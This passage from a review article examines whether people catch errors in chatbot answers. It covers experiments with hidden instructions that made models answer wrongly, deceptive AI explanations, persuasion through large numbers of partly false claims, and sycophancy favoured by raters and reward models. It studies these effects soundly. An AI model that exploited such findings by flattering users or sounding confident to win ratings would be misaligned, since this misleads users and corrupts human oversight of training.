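|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Except in the last row, people separated right answers from wrong ones about as poorly as Bond and DePaulo's judges separated truths from lies. In the second experiment, the figure under time pressure was negative, but the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

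Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The figures do not quite establish this, because some participants must have thought of the wrong answer themselves and then found that the chatbot gave the same one. In the first experiment, a comparison group without a chatbot answered only 45.8% of the questions correctly, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway.

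The comparison group makes it possible to estimate how much harm the chatbot did. When it was set to give a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 31.5%. This average includes the many cases in which nobody opened the chatbot. If an unopened chatbot has no effect, the fall in accuracy where people did open it was

$$\frac{45.8 - 31.5}{0.528} \approx 27 \text{ percentage points}$$

where 0.528 is the share of these questions for which people opened it. The second experiment supports the assumption, since people who opened the chatbot once or never did about as well as people without one. A loss of 27 points is smaller than the 80% in the table might suggest, but it is large for errors that a few seconds of arithmetic would reveal.

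In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without these incentives. Because participants received the money and feedback together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Feedback may explain much of the difference, since it showed people that the chatbot was unreliable, but raters judging factual answers rarely get it so promptly.

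The bonus and feedback also made people better at the puzzles themselves. Without a chatbot, 64% of the group given both answered a question correctly, compared with 42% of the other group. When the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, the figures were 46% and 31%. The group with the bonus and feedback rejected more wrong answers, probably in part because more of them had worked out the right one. But wrong chatbot answers still lowered their accuracy by 19 points, compared with 12 points for the other group.

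People who reject a wrong answer do not always find the right one. Across all three experiments, people who had opened a wrong answer followed it 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 7% of the time. Under time pressure, only 6% rejected it and solved the puzzle.

Participants had little sense of when the chatbot had misled them. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the third, participants rated their confidence after each question, and their ratings did not differ significantly between right and wrong chatbot answers.

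These participants were looking for help with a task, which makes them more like ordinary users than paid raters. Raters have more reason to doubt an answer because their job is to evaluate it, and experiments on the Moses illusion suggest that drawing attention to a possible error helps people notice it. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's solution is in almost the same position as Shaw and Nave's participants.

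### How much does expertise help?

Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between how well participants knew a topic and whether they missed errors in text about it. But with 12 participants, the study could have detected only a very strong relation, and six participants blamed a lack of expertise for their mistakes.

Research on doctors gives a clearer picture, although some of it concerns advice other than chatbot text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40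 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as beginners but still misread more than half of the images. A suggested category has no argument to examine, so the result may not apply to written explanations. An explanation gives an expert more chances to find a flaw but also more reasons to be persuaded.

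*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without them. Trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong outputs more often than other clinicians did. People also deferred more when an output was harder to verify. Adding a rationale did not reliably help, and it sometimes increased their trust in wrong recommendations.

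In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians made a second attempt at a diagnosis after seeing a language model's response, and a third after seeing its written reasoning. When the response was "biased" (the paper's term), their answers frequently stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimate is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 6 to almost 5,900. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a physician who recognizes bad advice and ignores it will keep the same answer too.

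The physicians were more likely to give a biased response a neutral or negative evaluation, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong at least some of the time. An expert's rating can reflect this even when the expert does not find the right diagnosis.

Experts can also fail to benefit from good answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study of written cases in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own. The physicians may have discounted correct answers or may not have asked the questions that would have produced them.

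General ability gives readers some protection against errors outside their specialism. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, wrong chatbot answers misled people less if they scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking, and more if they had greater trust in AI.

### Would readers catch rarer and subtler errors?

The experiments with chatbots and tweets differ in almost every respect that could affect detection.

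| | Model | Source of the errors | Share of answers wrong | Time per answer | Result for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Model invented them on request | 67% | Under a minute | 25% of minor and 48% of major inventions detected, without warning |
| Spitale and colleagues | GPT-3 | Model wrote them on request | 50% | About 20 seconds | 89% detected |
| Kabir and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Model's own mistakes | 63% | About two minutes | 61% detected, with web search and code |
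| Shaw and Nave | GPT-4o | Hidden instructions | About 50% | Unlimited or 30 seconds | 20% rejected in the first experiment, 42% with bonus and feedback |

At least half of the answers in each of these experiments were wrong, so participants had good reason to keep looking for errors. A reader who has seen 50 correct answers in a row may stop looking. Street and Richardson's work on lie detection suggests that how often people expect to meet falsehoods influences their early judgements. None of these experiments varied the share of wrong answers, so we can't tell from them how large this effect is for model text, but it probably means that readers catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use.

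When errors are rare, most of the statements readers reject can be true, even if readers detect errors far better than people detect lies. Suppose people judged 1,000 of GPT-3's tweets as well as Spitale and colleagues' participants did, but only 50 were false. They would catch about 44 of the false tweets and wrongly reject about 152 of the true ones.

Subtler errors are a more serious problem. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the same readers caught minor inventions about half as often as major ones on the same subject. As models improve, the errors that remain will probably also be harder to detect, because developers find and correct obvious mistakes more easily than hidden ones. GPT-3.5 already made very few syntax errors in 2023, but programmers still missed many of its other mistakes.

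All three models in the table are much less capable than those in use in late 2026. Their age matters most for findings about how often a model is wrong, such as the 52% of ChatGPT answers with errors. It matters less for how often people notice a particular mistake, which depends on the mistake and on what the reader knows. Shaw and Nave's result depends least on the model's age, because they chose the wrong answers themselves. A newer model with the same instructions would give the same wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, possibly with a better explanation.

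The 89% detection rate for GPT-3's false tweets is the least likely to apply to ordinary ratings, because people rarely ask chatbots about claims as widely debunked as a flat Earth. The 25% rate for minor inventions is a more realistic starting point for a rater who reads quickly on an unfamiliar subject and does not check. Even that rate may be too high for long answers, since people in these experiments judged only a short text or a single solution.

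## What makes a wrong answer look right?

Readers who don't check an answer have to judge it by how it looks, and many think they can recognise a bad answer this way. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, using mostly open questions. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. Of these, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and another 5% relied on intuition or common sense.

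People can only describe the hallucinations they noticed, so the survey makes poor quality look like a more useful sign of error than it is. A reader who relies on that sign will miss an invented date in a well-organised paragraph. One respondent recognised this problem, writing, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Poor quality helps readers detect errors only when wrong answers are worse written than right ones, and a model can write equally clearly about real and invented events. The experiments on ease of reading suggest that clear writing may also make a claim slightly easier to believe.

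Several other features of an answer make people more likely to believe it. Researchers measure the effect of each by changing that feature alone and keeping the facts the same.

### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

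With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were compared at random, participants had given the right one a higher probability of being correct 59% or 60% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, Bond and DePaulo's judges of strangers' honesty would score about 57%, and Kumar and colleagues' hoax readers scored 66%.

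In a further experiment with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Different participants saw the same question with explanations of different lengths, so length was unrelated to correctness.

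Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling whether it was right. The chance that they rated a right answer above a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. Most participants didn't know the subjects well enough to check the extra hundred words in a long explanation. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Specialists might be better able to use the longer explanations.

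### Confident and hedged wording

The same experiment varied whether explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For all three models, participants' confidence rose with the confidence stated in the explanation.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers introduced by "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. The figures listed for these and other phrases are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%) and "I'm fairly sure it's" (68%) would then be about four judgements and could be due to chance, but chance can't explain a range from 4% to 96%.

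People relied on answers that began "I would answer it's" 68% of the time, although the phrase doesn't indicate how certain the answer is. They seem to take an answer without a hedge as a fairly confident one. This matters because a model's answer may include no sign of doubt unless someone asks for it. In the example Steyvers and colleagues print, GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation opens with "The answer is".

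Asking a model to hedge can also change the content of its answer. In the same example, the question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When instructed to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some of the fall in participants' confidence may therefore have come from bad arguments added to make the answer sound unsure.

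### A chat instead of an article

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the format of a text affects how readily people believe it. In two experiments, 1,222 participants received the same information as a Wikipedia page, as a recording of ChatGPT typing, or as speech from Amazon's Alexa. Half of the passages each person received were accurate. In the first experiment, each of the others contained two to four errors, some of which people could find without outside knowledge. For example, one passage advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that the wolf doesn't notice them.

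In both experiments, participants were better at telling accurate passages from flawed ones when they read them on the encyclopedia page than when they heard them from Alexa. The evidence for typed chat is weaker. Participants did significantly worse with it than with the encyclopedia page in the second experiment but not in the first, although the abstract presents the advantage of static text over both alternatives as a general finding. Brand reputation doesn't explain the results, because removing the product names in the second experiment made no significant difference. Participants said they generally trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, but they rated individual passages as more credible in the two conversational formats.

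The participants only watched or listened, and Anderl and colleagues think a real conversation would have a stronger effect. Paid raters often read finished answers side by side, so they may be less affected than ordinary users.

A later experiment suggests the effect isn't specific to AI. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts, as an article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One false text promoted drinking urine as a treatment, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. The table shows average credibility on a scale from 1 to 5.

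| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format had no significant effect on belief in the true texts. But the difference in belief between true and false texts was about one point for articles and only half a point for ChatGPT conversations. The forum post raised belief in the false claims even more, although its apparent author was a person. This suggests that the conversational style was the cause, but the formats differed in other ways. The article had a photograph, and the forum user's name suggested medical expertise. Because there were only two false texts, we can learn little about other subjects from the exact sizes of the differences. On average, people leaned towards doubting the false texts in all three formats.

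### Reasons for a false claim

An explanation can persuade by its content as well as its length. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could change their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

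| Effect on average belief (points) | Wrong verdict alone | Further effect of a reason |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines, which the system called true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines, which the system called false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

Adding reasons made wrong verdicts more convincing, but about 70% of the total effect came from the verdict alone. A bare "This is true" gives the reader nothing to evaluate, so participants must have been deferring to the system. Their only grounds for doing so were that it was an AI system that appeared to be checking facts.

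Danry and colleagues also found that reasons for wrong verdicts changed people's ratings more than reasons for right ones did. This is the claim in the paper's title, but the comparison was not part of the preregistered analysis. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possible explanation is that people usually lean towards the truth about news before getting any help, as Pfänder and Altay's review found. A wrong verdict then has more room to change their ratings than a correct one, which often confirms what they already think.

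Readers did reject some bad reasoning. The researchers classed a reason as logically invalid if it wouldn't establish the verdict even if it were true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid reasons than with valid ones, which is about as much as adding a reason had raised it. For example, one false headline said that the American health organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and GPT-3's supporting reason described a bus tour with a different name. Readers can see without looking anything up that such a tour, even if real, wouldn't make the headline true, but to catch an invented fact in a valid argument they would have to know or check the facts.

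Participants' scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference to how far the wrong verdicts moved them, although intelligence test scores did make a difference in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when the system gave reasons for them. Danry and colleagues suspect these participants were overconfident, but did not objectively measure their knowledge.

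One of the paper's own examples shows that a plausible reason can fool careful checkers. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and the explanation it labels honest is that the box has matte black paint. Flight recorders are actually bright orange, as stated in the explanation it labels deceptive. All five authors had independently checked the explanations, after instruction from a professional fact-checker. The results above come from news headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

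### Many claims at once

The largest experiments on persuasion by language models measured changes in opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk to models that tried to change their minds on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

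Telling models to supply many facts was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. It also made some models less accurate. Under this strategy, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. In conversations designed to maximize persuasion, models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, they made an average of 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. That works out to roughly seven false claims in a conversation designed to maximize persuasion and one in an average conversation.

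Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. For two open models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. But among models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

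The false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers instructed one model to fabricate information, it didn't become significantly more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Across all the conditions, though, conversations with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. Falsehoods may simply become more common when a model produces as many facts as it can.

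In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models also outperformed professional fundraisers at changing opinions and getting people to give real money to charity.

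Volume seems to explain most of this advantage. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims apparently contributed too.

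Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If raters judge long answers in the same way, each extra claim, true or false, could make an answer seem more informative.

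These experiments didn't measure how many false claims people believed. Opinions on taxation or immigration have no agreed correct answer, and people can change them for good reasons. Participants gave one rating for a whole conversation, not for each claim. The question about lying was also as much about honesty as accuracy, and a participant who spotted a wrong figure may have thought it was an innocent mistake. Most of the shift in opinion was temporary, but a preference rating records only the immediate impression. Among people who returned five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

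Some persuasion experiments do concern facts. Researchers have used conversations with models to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can also increase it. Danry and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence on individual claims because it compares belief in each headline with whether it was true.

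### When is a cue worth using?

A reader who can't check an answer has to judge it some other way, and confidence is a reasonable cue if confident answers are more often right. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, get 80 right and sound confident in most of their answers. Model A usually sounds confident when it is right and hedges when it is wrong. Model B hedges on one in ten of its answers, at the same rate for right and wrong ones.

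| | Model A, right | Model A, wrong | Model B, right | Model B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 72 | 4 | 72 | 18 |
| Hedged | 8 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

Model A's confident answers are right 95% of the time (72 of 76), and its hedged answers only 33% of the time. Model B's answers are right 80% of the time whether they are confident or hedged, so their tone gives no information about whether they are right. A reader who approves confident answers and rejects hedged ones would catch 16 of model A's 20 errors but only two of model B's. This reader's discernment would be 70 percentage points with model A and zero with model B.

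Bayes' rule expresses the difference as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{confident})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{confident})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{confident} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{confident} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Before considering tone, a reader should put the odds that an answer is right at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Model A sounds confident in 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so a confident tone multiplies the odds by 90/20, or 4.5, raising them to 18 to 1. Model B sounds confident equally often in right and wrong answers, so a confident tone leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

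The same rule applies to length, good writing or the number of facts in an answer. If the fraction is below 1, the feature is a reason to doubt the answer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's claims were less likely to be accurate when it filled its replies with facts, so a reader would have been wrong to treat the abundance of facts as a sign of reliability.

Readers usually can't work out this fraction. They can see whether an answer is confident or hedged but not whether it is right, so models A and B look much alike to them. A cue that works for one model may fail for another, particularly if training has rewarded confident wording.

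Models have information about their own accuracy that their ordinary wording doesn't convey. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to its answers. Right answers had a higher probability than wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time, while the equivalent figure for participants reading the ordinary explanations was only 59% or 60%.

To estimate what better wording could achieve, the researchers reanalyzed existing ratings from their second experiment, keeping only those where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In this subset, people told right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations, for all three models. Their estimates were also closer to the models' actual accuracy. However, the questions all had short answers, for which a single probability is easy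 to calculate. A long answer may contain dozens of claims that deserve different degrees of confidence.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could see that an answer was doubtful, which is enough for a rater to mark it down, but they didn't know enough to find the right one.

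## How much does correctness count when people choose between answers?

A preference rating combines accuracy, completeness, tone and anything else the rater cares about into a single judgment, so a rater who notices a false statement still has to decide how much it matters. An answer with an error can therefore win because raters missed the error, or because they noticed it and preferred the answer anyway.

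### One score, ten kinds of error

Hosking and colleagues measured how much each kind of error lowers an overall score. They gathered 900 answers to requests to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. Four models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were existing texts such as professional summaries. One group of crowdworkers checked each answer for the ten types of error. A separate group, who never saw the list of errors, scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

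The researchers then used Lasso regression to predict an answer's score from its errors. Each type of error has a weight, the expected drop in the score when that error is present and the others don't change. Lasso sets a weight to zero if the error adds too little to the prediction. Six of the ten types kept a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller ones. Frequency doesn't explain the difference, since crowdworkers found factual errors in about 6% of answers and refusals in only about 2%.

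The small weight for factual errors doesn't prove that people care little about them. The crowdworkers who marked errors were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but those who gave the overall scores were not, and people can't penalise an error they haven't noticed. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and unreliable marks push a regression weight towards zero. The result still shows that an overall score contains little information about factual errors.

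The crowdworkers who marked errors also gave overall scores, which correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for specific errors first changes how people judge the whole answer. This is plausible, but people's general impressions of an answer also seem to influence how they mark errors, and that could produce the same pattern.

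### Errors in an assertive tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had models write 1,500 answers, some under hidden instructions. These told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Because the instructions might change how many errors an answer actually contained, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The table shows how often each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

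| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in authoritative answers, although the researchers found twice as many errors in those as in uncertain answers. Crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the wrong answers written in an authoritative tone, 21% of those written without a style instruction, and 57% of those written in an uncertain tone. These limits assume that every answer they marked was wrong.

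These limits are rough. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 14 wrong answers out of 57 authoritative ones and 6 out of 48 uncertain ones, so the true error rates may differ less than the table suggests. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased. But crowdworkers missed most factual errors in every row except the one for uncertain answers.

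The crowdworkers were told to check facts but had little time to do it. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent less than three minutes looking for seven types of error in two answers.

Across all the answers, overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues caution that they can't tell which causes which. Assertive answers may be better, or people may perceive good answers as assertive. There is some evidence that tone affects scores, since answers written to sound authoritative scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and those written to sound uncertain scored lowest. However, the instruction to sound uncertain also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lowered scores more than any other error in the first experiment.

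One of the models, Llama 2, was trained with RLHF, and its answers were more assertive than those of other models with similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but they consider it preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in data that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had collected to train helpful assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how well the features predicted the raters' choices:

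$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice. The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, almost as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (about 72%). Features that people can name therefore seem to account for most of what that reward model could predict.

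Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. But no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, which would take an answer from 50% to 56% against an otherwise equal one.

One objection is that a good answer should usually agree with a user who makes a true claim. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore classified users' claims by whether they were valid, and measured how far each answer endorsed them. Their grader, a language model, matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. They applied it to Anthropic's data and two other collections. One came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous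 answers to their own prompts. The other, Community Alignment, contains choices by people in five countries and was designed for studying differences in values.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Leaving out ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in the third. For Anthropic's data, this is close to what Sharma and colleagues found, although the methods differed. The researchers disagree more about how to interpret the preference than about its size. Sharma and colleagues emphasise that it is among the strongest in the data, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasise that it is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

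Their own results include an exception. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. For valid factual claims, the margin was only 14.2 points. For the same kinds of invalid claims, the margin was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena voters have usually made the claim themselves, and people may be more willing to see a stranger corrected than to be corrected.

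Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people prefer a correction to a persuasive falsehood. They wrote messages in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers, with no internet access, then chose between a reply that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. (The researchers measured difficulty by how likely Claude 2 considered the misconception to be true.)

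The replies that agreed with the misconceptions were much more persuasive than ordinary mistakes. The researchers prompted a model to write sycophantic replies, generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. The experiment shows that people sometimes choose a very persuasive false answer over a true one, but not how often they do so with a model's normal answers. The crowdworkers who chose the false reply may have believed it or thought it was better written. They weren't choosing it because it flattered them, since they hadn't expressed the misconceptions themselves.

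The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 was much less favourable to short corrections. It scored a false reply that agreed with the user above a correction without details 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply still won 45% of the time. This test, too, favoured the false replies, because a reward model had already selected them from thousands.

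### Formatting and length in public votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, uses its votes to rank models. In 2024, Li and colleagues added answer length and formatting to the site's ranking formula, an adjustment called style control. It changed the ranking but couldn't show whether style was misleading voters or accompanied better answers, according to Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*. They applied a similar method to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works in the same way. Their formula extends the Bradley-Terry model:

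$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f\right)$$

The terms $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers in feature $f$, measured in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that difference predicts the vote.

When the formula included all the features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning. The same increase in length raised the odds by 8.3%, and in varied vocabulary by 16.8%. These effects are small, since 11% higher odds raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. Length mattered much more when answers were short, probably because a slightly longer answer is then often more complete.

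Small effects can still change a ranking when many models have similar scores. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's own leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Adjusting the ranking for style did not bring it closer to other measures of ability, which it should have done if style only misled voters. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. For 38 models, the correlation was 0.717 with the unadjusted ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for all the features. On six other benchmarks, adjusting for formatting also gave a slightly lower correlation, though all of these differences could be due to chance. One explanation Zilinskas and colleagues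 offer is that stronger models also organise their answers more clearly. Adjusting for style would then remove evidence of quality along with any bias.

Nobody checked whether the answers in these votes were correct, so the votes can't show how often a well-formatted wrong answer beats a plain right one. To find out, researchers would have to vary the formatting while keeping the content the same. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations in a similar way, but they measured people's confidence in an answer, not which of two answers people chose.

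### Crowdworkers and experts

Developers might hire experts to avoid some of these problems. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowdworkers using MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts gave different verdicts half of the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups' verdicts differed in 23.6% of these comparisons, including cases where only one group called a tie. In 9.2%, the groups chose opposite winners.

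This does not show that the experts were right, because the dataset contains no gold labels. Each comparison also had only two experts, so we can't tell how often another two would have chosen the opposite winner. Some of the 9.2% may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement rather than expertise. Jha found a similar rate in MT-Bench, another collection of human votes, where the benchmark's creators and outside experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons on which each group's members agreed with each other.

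Despite these differences, both groups ranked the six models in MultiPref in exactly the same order. The same was true of the six models in MT-Bench. Disagreements about individual answers can cancel out when a ranking averages thousands of them. Jha warns against taking much comfort from this. Changing from experts to crowdworkers typically shifted a model's win rate by about two points, and two of the models in MultiPref were only 0.8 points apart. With more models in the same range, the gaps between them become smaller. Jha estimates the chance that changing raters would move at least one model in the ranking:

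| Models in the ranking | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking is weak evidence of how much different raters would change its training. Jha suspects that they would change it, but did not train a reward model.

Jha tested three language models as judges on a sample of the MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because the models learned from crowdworkers' ratings during training, but Jha had no information about their training data. A developer who reports that an AI judge agrees with people should therefore say whether those people were crowdworkers or experts. Each judge also reversed its verdict in at least 23% of cases when Jha swapped the order of the two answers.

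### Comparisons or checklists?

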